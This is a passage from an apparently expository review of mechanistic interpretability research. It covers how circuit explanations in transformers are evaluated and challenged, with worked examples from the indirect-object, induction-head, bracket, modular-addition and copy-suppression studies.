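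Methods can legitimately disagree because they test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its correct circuit is known. The program uses information about word position, which is the same for every text. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection that carries it seems unnecessary, while zero ablation destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. In the indirect-object task, zero ablation tests for a circuit that makes the model output a name and then determines which name, while mean ablation tests only for the second part.

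A faithfulness score means little without the exact ablation method used to measure it. The indirect-object circuit's 87% score could change under a different method, and Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had used one. This doesn't make the circuit an illusion.

### Formal tests and worst cases

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, asked how six published circuits compare with an ideal one. They used three strict tests:

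- Equivalence: on a random text, the circuit should be about as likely to beat the full model as to lose to it, with a win rate between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing most edges from random paths added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
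|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The indirect-object circuit fails all three tests. Some of its edges are unnecessary, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges with little effect. This doesn't contradict the earlier minimality result, because Wang and colleagues tested heads rather than edges and could choose, for each head, a set K that made that head important.

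Failing these tests does not necessarily mean that a circuit has a serious flaw. A circuit that always scored slightly lower than the model would fail the equivalence test, even if the difference had no practical importance. Passing can also be weak evidence for a circuit. A circuit passes the first two tests if the data fail to show a problem, and the team did not measure how often the tests miss real problems. The induction circuit also had an advantage because it came from a very small model.

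Shi and colleagues then compared the circuits with random ones. The indirect-object circuit matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. A random selection of parts would hardly ever do this, so the circuit clearly captures something real about the model. Oddly, though, with resampled activations, ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model. The amount of damage therefore doesn't reliably show how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

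These tests mostly concern typical behaviour. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the texts on which a circuit does worst. They compared all the next-token probabilities of the model, p, with those of the circuit, q, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the circuit's and the model's predictions agree exactly. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 2.49 would mean 8%.

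For each sentence, they took replacement activations from a sentence with different names. In one version, the two sentences shared the same place and object, as in the original dataset. In the other, they could differ in these too. Each version covered a million pairs of sentences:

| Replacement sentence | Mean | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same place and object | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
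| Any place and object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The second version replaces information that earlier tests had left alone, which may seem unfair. In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso say that places and objects shouldn't matter under the proposed mechanism. This is a good argument against the claim that the 26 heads are all the model needs in any such sentence, but a weaker one against the original claim, which took the rest of the context as given. In many of the worst cases, the circuit's top answer was "them" instead of a name, so it may have lost the information that a single name should come next.

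The first version is harder to dismiss because the circuit failed on an ordinary text. In that text, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and the last sentence begins "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model's top answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob", by a wide margin. The circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that other parts of the model become active in romantic contexts. This is still a guess, since the dataset had only eight objects and sentences about basketballs were also among the worst.

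With matched replacements, the circuit for choosing a later year avoided such failures. Its divergence never rose above 0.60, and its top answers in the ten worst cases were all acceptable. It had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so a circuit can be far from ideal and still behave reliably on its own task.

### Circuit evaluation in 2026

Researchers now have shared benchmarks for circuits, but still no score that reliably identifies the better of two. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, at least removes one arbitrary choice, the size of the circuit. It tests circuits of many sizes and combines the results into two numbers. If k is the share of the model's edges in a circuit and f(C_k) is that circuit's faithfulness, with 1 meaning the same performance as the model, then

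CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task well, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they match the model. Suppose a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 at half of the sizes and 1.5 at the other half. The method has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0.5. A method whose circuits match the model at every size also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining its full algorithm.

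*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding parts with negative effects. A method that ranks the negative name movers highly, as it should, will include them even in small circuits, which lowers those circuits' faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses CMD to compare search methods on Llama 3.1, a much newer model than GPT-2.

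Scores still depend heavily on the test sentences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores for circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2 using different versions of the indirect-object task. One circuit, found on sentences that name the recipient first, as in "Mary and John", scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences with the names reversed. The circuit found on the reversed sentences scored 0.12 on them and −0.25 on the recipient-first sentences. Both circuits scored higher on the reversed order, and the order of the names in the test mattered more than which sentences the circuit came from. Miller and colleagues had found the same tendency in the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand.

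*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of faithfulness as a way to choose circuits. It compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to see whether the more faithful one, meaning the one with the lower KL divergence from the model, also gave the model's answers more often on new prompts. The circuits came from four automatic search methods, applied to four tasks in ordinary language models. With resampled activations, the more faithful circuit did worse on new prompts in 18% of pairs overall, and in 13% to 24% depending on the search method. The overall rate rose to 28% with mean ablation and 41% with zero ablation.

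Most of these mistakes were small. With resampled activations, the circuit wrongly chosen for its faithfulness was on average only 1 to 2 percentage points worse. Some disagreement is also expected, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely and still get more top answers wrong. Geng and colleagues measured the answers with resampling too, so the problem they describe also affects their standard of comparison. The larger errors under zero ablation are harder to dismiss. For one search method, the wrongly chosen circuit was almost 12 points worse on average.

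In this study, the published indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts, while the published circuit for Python documentation did so on only 34%. Agreement on answers is a lenient test because it ignores how confident the circuit is, and a 1% failure rate is compatible with the bad cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found. Still, for typical sentences from the templates, the 26 heads and their connections seem to be enough to choose the right name, as long as the MLP layers are present.

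Geng and colleagues think faithfulness goes wrong because ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. They took 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, this reversed the ranking, both on the prompts used to find the restoration and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some successes may be luck. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections outside the circuits was enough, and these were often the inputs to a single part of the model.

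The induction heads in the causal scrubbing experiment similarly relied on small, regular contributions from first-layer heads that the two-head account leaves out. If such contributions are common, a circuit diagram should list both the heads that do the main computation and the inputs those heads need to work normally. Ablation can show that a circuit needs these inputs, but explaining what they do takes further work.

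## Ruling out other explanations that fit the same evidence

A circuit can do well on ablation tests and still be the wrong explanation, because a different explanation of the same model might do equally well. Attention patterns alone fit the widest range of competing explanations.

### Bracket strings and nearly arbitrary attention

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that continue strings of brackets. Brackets must close in the right order, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The obvious way to choose the next closing bracket is to find the most recent bracket still open. A head that did this would attend mostly to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such heads.

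Wen and colleagues proved that a model can solve the task without this pattern. Their theorem covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and nesting depth. Let s(x, y) be the second layer's score for attending from the current bracket y to an earlier bracket x. Under mild conditions, the model can predict optimally on strings of every length only if, for each matching pair, the gap

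s(open, y) − s(close, y)

is the same for every closing bracket y that leaves something open. This balance condition is also sufficient, given suitable embeddings and a large enough MLP.

The condition exists because a completed pair of brackets doesn't affect what comes next, so the contributions of its two brackets must cancel. If they left a remainder, repeating the pair enough times would make the remainder outweigh everything else, and the model could no longer determine which bracket to close.

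Take the string "[()", in which only "[" is still open. Suppose that "[" writes a vector u when the head attends to it, "(" writes v, and ")" writes −2v. Two very different attention patterns then give the same result:

| Attention to "[" | Attention to "(" | Attention to ")" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7u |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1u |

Layer normalisation rescales both sums to the same length, so the MLP receives the same input in both cases. In a heatmap of the second pattern, the model would appear to be concentrating on the pair that no longer matters. If ")" wrote −v instead, uniform attention would work too. Wen and colleagues trained models with fixed uniform attention, and these were over 99% accurate. The scores of the opening brackets can vary almost freely, but each closing bracket's score depends on its partner's.

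To see what training produces, rather than what the theorem shows is possible, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer from 40 random starts. The models were at least 97% accurate, but most didn't have the expected attention pattern. The team compared pairs of runs by adding up the squared differences between their attention fractions on a string of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 for models with information about position and 2.27 for models without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to output only each bracket's type and depth, so the variety depends heavily on how constrained the rest of the model is.

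They also proved that one can approximate any transformer by taking a larger random one with four times as many layers and just setting some of its weights to zero. Some of the layers then perform the computation, and the others pass their input along unchanged. Since these idle layers can be anywhere, two models that do completely different things can share any chosen weight matrix.

These results rule out explanations that rest on one head's attention pattern or on one matrix, but not those that follow a whole path through the weights. Wen and colleagues say that their work doesn't contradict circuit-level research. In the example above, anyone who looked at what "(" and ")" write would notice the cancellation. The balance condition is itself a statement about a product of embeddings, keys and queries, and it helps predict how well models handle longer strings. When models trained on strings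 of fewer than 28 brackets were tested on strings of 400 to 500, those that violated the condition more did worse, and a training method that reduced the violation improved performance.

The bracket models expose a weakness in explanations that cover only the attention heads, because the MLP in these models has to compute the last open bracket from the sum. This weakness doesn't affect the account of the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues derived in models without MLPs, but it does affect the indirect-object circuit, whose explanation leaves out the MLP layers.

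### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even when an explanation covers every step, other explanations may fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

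They first looked for circuits by running every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and 85 parts computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways of labelling its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of building XOR from gates and searching for neurons that could act as each gate. For an algorithm to pass, changing a gate's value had to affect the output in the same way as making the corresponding change to the neurons. Both algorithms passed, and the search found 159 perfect matches.

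One set of activations can support two labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. Both labels fit perfectly, but the neuron is adding its inputs. Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from forcing true-or-false labels onto continuous quantities, and a numerical description would avoid it.

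When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a circuit like the induction head. XOR has only four distinct inputs, and a single redundant neuron can turn one circuit into two. A circuit also passed if its final answers were right, even if its exact outputs differed from the network's. It didn't have to account for the parts left out, which the completeness test of Wang and colleagues requires. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this kind, but they doubt that preferring the smallest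 explanation would be enough to solve the problem. They also argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models needs to show why. An exhaustive search is impossible in a model like GPT-2, so nobody can make the same count there.

### One algorithm or two?

Rival explanations of the same evidence sometimes make different predictions, which a closer measurement can test. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. This works like arithmetic on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues had earlier concluded that a small transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm.

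In a similar transformer with uniform attention, they found evidence of another method, the Pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the two algorithms give a possible answer c these logits, apart from scale:

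Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock, w is 30 degrees. The sums 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both have the answer 1, and Clock gives that answer a logit of 1 in both cases. Pizza gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. Both algorithms still give the right answer the highest logit, so accuracy on these sums doesn't distinguish them.

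When the team isolated a single circle in the uniform-attention model, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits. The Clock formula explained 75%, which might have seemed a good fit without the Pizza result for comparison. The team also checked whether small changes to the two numbers' embeddings affect the logits in the same way, as they should if the model uses Pizza. The similarity was 99% in the uniform-attention model and 33% in a standard transformer.

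Zhong and colleagues could turn one type of model into the other by changing how strongly the learned attention pattern was applied, and wider models needed it applied more strongly to become Clocks. Models can also solve the task in other ways. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that solved it had circular embeddings, and the share was around 10% in models with two to four layers.

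Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the circular models use two algorithms, Clock and Pizza. They grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle and analysed each group as a whole. In the two example models that Zhong and colleagues released, the inputs to these neurons formed almost the same flat disc, as they would if both models used Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both models as versions of one abstract method that differ in detail.

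If this is correct, the best-known explanation of a network for modular addition was wrong about a central step. But the measured differences between the models' logits remain, so the models can share an intermediate representation without being identical. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is. Likewise, an induction head that matches one token and one that matches three in a row fit the same coarse description, but they behave differently when only the last token matches.

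### Simplifications that break on new inputs

Explanations can also agree on every text in a test and disagree on other texts. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), using strings with 20 types of brackets, nested up to 10 deep in training. Their two-layer models learned roughly the solution a person would write by hand. The first layer calculated nesting depth, and the second attended to the most recent open bracket. Wen and colleagues had rarely seen this pattern, so training can produce readable attention on this task but doesn't reliably do so.

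The team then simplified the second layer with methods that researchers often use to interpret models. One method kept only the directions in which the queries and keys varied most. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so researchers relying on the simplified model would have expected failures that didn't happen.

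Another simplification gave all the attention to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, so anyone judging the original by the simplified model would have thought the original more reliable than it was. This simplification doesn't use any data, so avoiding data-dependent simplifications doesn't fully solve the problem.

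Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict Java code one character at a time, when they tested the models on code with deeper nesting or in other programming languages. The size of the gap depended on the type of prediction. The researchers suggest the gap is larger when a model has to use one feature precisely, and smaller when many local clues point to the same answer.

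A circuit is also a simplified model, so a high faithfulness score on one set of sentences is only limited evidence that it will be faithful on others. Induction heads have passed a demanding test of generalization on repeated random tokens, but most of the evidence for the indirect-object circuit comes from sentences built on a few templates.

### Random networks as a control

Some methods might find patterns that look meaningful in any network, even an untrained one. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features, are the clearest example. Researchers often evaluate a feature by having a language model describe the texts that activate it, then testing whether the description can be used to predict where the feature is active in other texts.

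*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. The features of the random copies often scored about as well as those of the trained models, especially in the larger models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

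In the random copies, features mostly responded to one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "small", which makes them easy to describe. A random network can still keep different words apart. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features also had accurate descriptions. The average score doesn't show this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high score doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, not that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

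In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. When the team used features to make targeted edits to a model, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. One version allowed each feature's direction to move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. This rule still lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction that was initially perpendicular to it.

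Korznikov and colleagues also tested normal autoencoders on artificial data containing 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the 3,200 features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four still reproduced 71% of the variance in the data.

This objection applies less to attention-head circuits. Composition scores and eigenvalue ratios have known values for random matrices. Shi and colleagues compared published circuits with random ones, and Kundu's tests of reading weights included untrained networks. But studies that label heads by describing the texts that activate them need a random model for comparison as much as autoencoder studies do.

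### Proofs as the strictest check

Experiments test a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. Gross and colleagues studied one-head models that output the largest of four numbers, and they treat a proof as a worst-case ablation. The explanation specifies how the important parts of the model work. For everything else, they substitute the values that would harm the model's answer most, and they count an answer as correct only if it remains correct with those values.

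The shorter proofs save work by checking fewer cases. In these models, for example, if the answer is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that combine them. The team ran 102 proof strategies on every model. Some of the average results show how the guarantee changes with the amount of computation:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
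|---|---|---|
| No explanation, only the model's answer to every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The division into attention table, output table and direct path | 2²⁵ | 95% |
| Also the finding that the head attends more to larger numbers | 2²¹ | 70% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2²¹ | 35% |

The last two rows show how much a proof's result depends on knowing which parts of a model vary together. Suppose the right answer's lead over its closest rival is the sum of two contributions, which are 10 and 0 for one input number and 0 and 10 for another. The lead is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each contribution separately gets 0, as though the input could be both numbers at once. A proof that first groups the parts that depend on the same number gets 10.

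Better explanations also led to better guarantees for proofs of the same length. Some proof strategies assume that an attention score depends only on the size of the number the head attends to. Their guarantees tended to be higher for models where this assumption was more accurate, though the relationship was loose.

The main obstacle is that small errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix behind the attention table separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out in full, but that uses the computation the shorter proof was meant to save. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. The difficulty would probably be worse in a language model with dozens of layers than in their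 model, which had one layer, no MLP and no layer normalisation.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents these proofs as a general way to grade explanations of how a model works, because the guarantee reflects an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof reflects its simplicity. It lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method.

A proof doesn't show that an explanation is the only one, because two different explanations could each support a proof. It does rule out the kind of surprise that Friedman and colleagues found, at least for the inputs it covers. For an induction-head circuit in a language model, a proof would have to cover an enormous range of texts, and that set would be hard to define.

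### When prediction and control are enough

One reply is the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and change what a model does. They mention a dispute over a method for finding and editing variables inside a network. Critics objected that the edits might work by activating normally dormant pathways, in which case the explanation would misdescribe the mechanism. Defenders answered in part that the explanation still allowed prediction and control.

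This is a good reply when the competing explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention that matters for the purpose. Physicists can use either Lagrange's or Hamilton's equations to describe a pendulum because both give the same predictions. An engineer who wants a model to stop repeating itself may need to know only that switching off certain heads stops the repetition without harming anything else.

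The reply is weaker when the explanations make the same predictions only on the inputs people have tried. The Clock and Pizza explanations both predict correct sums, but they make different predictions about which sums are hardest for a network, so someone with the wrong explanation would look for errors in the wrong sums.

It also doesn't support the existence claim, which is about the mechanism the weights implement. K-composition and copying positions predict the same behaviour on repeated text, so distinguishing them takes an experiment where their predictions differ. Removing what the previous-token head contributes to the later head's keys should stop induction if the later head relies on K-composition, but not if it relies on copied positions.

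## Checking whether a circuit holds on other text and in larger models

Wang and colleagues named the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small for lowering the logits of names in sentences about two people. This is only a small part of what one of them, head 7 of layer 10, does. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the head on a large collection of web text that resembles the model's training data. If earlier layers predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war".

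### How much of one head a label explains

Part of the evidence for copy suppression comes from the weights. GPT-2 small has MLP layers, so the token-to-token tables of a one-layer model don't apply directly. McDougall and colleagues instead passed each token's embedding through the first MLP layer and used the result in place of the embedding. This ignores the first attention layer, but the table's rows and columns still correspond to tokens. In the head's output table, for 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten it lowered most.

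For the attention table, the team used a predicted token as the query and an earlier token as the key. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's score was highest when the two were the same token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and logits, so the head might just be matching any two similar vectors. But the match was much weaker when the query was an ordinary token instead of a prediction, which counts against that explanation.

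The team then measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text the description covers:

share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

Here D_removed is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions when the head's direct contribution to the logits is replaced by an average, and D_kept is the divergence when only copy suppression remains. For example, if removing the head caused a divergence of 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression caused 0.023, the share would be 77%. The measured share was 76.9% overall and 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

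This is strong evidence that the label holds beyond the original test sentences, but it comes only partly from the weights. To isolate copy suppression, the team let the head act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They identified these tokens from activations. A stricter version that restricted the queries preserved less of the effect. The description also omits exactly when the head acts and how strongly.

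Copy suppression explains why one of the negative heads started to help when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts the right name less confidently, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this experiment to the two negative heads. The backup name movers seem to work differently, and the team could not fully explain them.

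### Heads with more than one job

Head 7 of layer 10 may be unusual in having one main job. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) split the output of each attention layer in GPT-2 small into features and worked out which heads write each feature. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each of the model's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated jobs. This figure is rough because it depends on people's judgement and on autoencoders, and even partly random autoencoders can produce readable features.

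The same method helped explain why models have so many induction heads. In GPT-2 small, some mainly respond when a long stretch of text matches an earlier one, while others respond to short matches. Tests on repeated random tokens can miss this difference because almost every match in the second copy of a long sequence is long.

Researchers have measured how much one attention head does besides the task it is named for. Successor heads map a token to the next item in a familiar sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "2" to "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied the clearest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 random passages of ordinary text. They took the cases where the head lowered the model's loss and sorted them by simple rules. Succession accounted for 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. The head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft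 Test Manager (", copies earlier tokens, and promotes items further along a sequence than the next one. Another 28.7% of the reduction fitted none of these categories.

The 38.2% for the successor head and the 76.9% for copy suppression measure different things, so they don't show that one head is understood twice as well as the other. But the successor head does show that a correct label can describe less than half of what a head contributes.

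*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports heads that perform several functions in newer open models, including Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. Kadem and Zheng suggest that each head performs more functions in larger models. They note that this limits what ablation can show, because removing such a head disrupts several functions at once.

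### Do different tasks use the same heads?

If every task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits might be no easier to understand than the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether the model also uses the indirect-object circuit for a task without names. Each prompt describes three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of one of them.

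GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They first looked for the indirect-object circuit in this larger model and found all the same types of head, but only one active negative name mover. That head attended only to the repeated name instead of to all the names, and it was the most important head of all.

They then traced the circuit for coloured objects. Of the 32 heads used across the two circuits, 25 were in both. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the heads that connect these two steps. For names, S-inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, while for colours, other heads steer them towards the object in the question.

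The circuits for two other tasks overlapped less with the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits. The circuit for choosing a later year had 18 parts, of which 3 were also in the indirect-object circuit and 4 in the coloured-objects circuit. For naming a country's capital, 4 of 16 parts were shared with both. High overlap between two tasks is therefore not automatic. The overlap between the indirect-object and coloured-objects circuits also isn't typical, since Merullo and colleagues chose coloured objects partly because the task seemed to need a similar strategy.

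They also used the circuit to change the model's behaviour. GPT-2 Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and its three S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When the team forced these heads and the negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong. The negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at wrong answers was bound to help. Changing the S-inhibition heads gave a more informative result. The copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit, and this change alone raised accuracy to 81.5%.

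In still larger models, the two tasks share fewer individual heads. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But in GPT-2 XL, at least five of the top heads for the names task did the same kind of job on the colours task, four of them copying and one suppressing. The tasks may therefore share types of head, and larger models may have more heads of each type.

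### The case for induction heads in 34 models

The most ambitious claim about circuits recurring across models is that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Olsson and colleagues made six arguments for it. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They studied 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion weights, and ran more than 50,000 ablations of heads, but none in their full-scale models.

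The first concerns timing. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats of loss. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models showed neither change. But the two changes could have a common cause, because models may learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms. For the large models, the team had only about 15 snapshots of training, so it is less surprising that the changes seemed to coincide.

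For their second argument, they made induction easier to learn. They gave each head a trainable number, r, between 0 and 1, that mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

new key_j = r × key_j + (1 − r) × key_{j−1}

A head can then find tokens by what came before them without help from an earlier layer. As predicted, one-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Access to the previous token's key is therefore enough to produce the jump in small models, but large models might also rely on other mechanisms.

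Ablation provides the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Models with MLP layers are harder to judge because in-context learning could also come from interactions between heads and MLP layers.

The fourth argument relies on examples from the 13-billion-weight model. Three of its heads passed the test on repeated random tokens. On other text, one simply copied repeated passages. Another, given the same text in several languages, attended to the word in another language whose translation should come next. The third, given made-up categories such as a month followed by an animal, put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category. These heads show that induction heads can take part in more abstract tasks, but three chosen examples can't show how common this is.

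The last two arguments extend what is known about small models. One is that the mechanism derived from their weights, which matches a token with its earlier copies, could also match similar tokens if the vectors it compares held more abstract information. The other is that the team's measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same too.

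Olsson and colleagues separately rated their evidence that induction heads account for some in-context learning and that they account for most of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models with MLP layers, the evidence for "some" was still strong and causal, but the evidence for "most" was medium and causal. For large models, the evidence for both claims was medium, and it was correlational and mechanistic for "some" but only correlational for "most". They rated the architecture experiment as weak evidence about large models, and the argument from similar measurements as only an analogy.

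### What the behavioural definition leaves out

Olsson and colleagues could survey 34 models only because they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random text, which they could test in a model of any size. Elhage and colleagues had analysed K-composition and eigenvalues, which is much more complicated in large models with MLP layers.

The survey shows that a behaviour recurs, but not that the weights behind it work the same way in each model. Olsson and colleagues report signs that some induction heads in GPT-2 rely on copied positions, a mechanism that isn't available to the models in their survey. At the time, they could not fully work out how the weights of induction heads function in any model with MLP layers. Kundu's experiment with Claude has since shown that it is possible to locate such heads from the weights of small models with MLP layers, but locating a head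 takes less evidence than deriving its whole mechanism.

Researchers still use the behavioural test in 2026. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) shows each model 50 random tokens twice and ranks the heads by induction score. It places the cut-off where the ranked scores level off, but always includes heads scoring above 0.3 and excludes those below 0.1.

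By this kind of test, induction heads are very common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines eight small open models and finds at least one head with an induction score of 0.87 or more in each, where a random head would score about 0.01. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds that small groups of heads carry induction in several open models:

| Model | Heads in the induction circuit | All heads |
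|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 3–6 | 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 384 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 256 |
| OLMoE (7 billion weights, 1 billion active at a time) | 4 | 256 |

These models are still small, and the heads don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* compares zero-ablating the top induction head with zero-ablating the MLP layer in the same block. In Pythia-70m, removing the head lowered a copying score by 1.41, and removing the MLP layer lowered it by 2.16. This doesn't show that the MLP layer does the copying, because an MLP layer has far more weights than a head. But an explanation that covers only the heads leaves out something the model needs.

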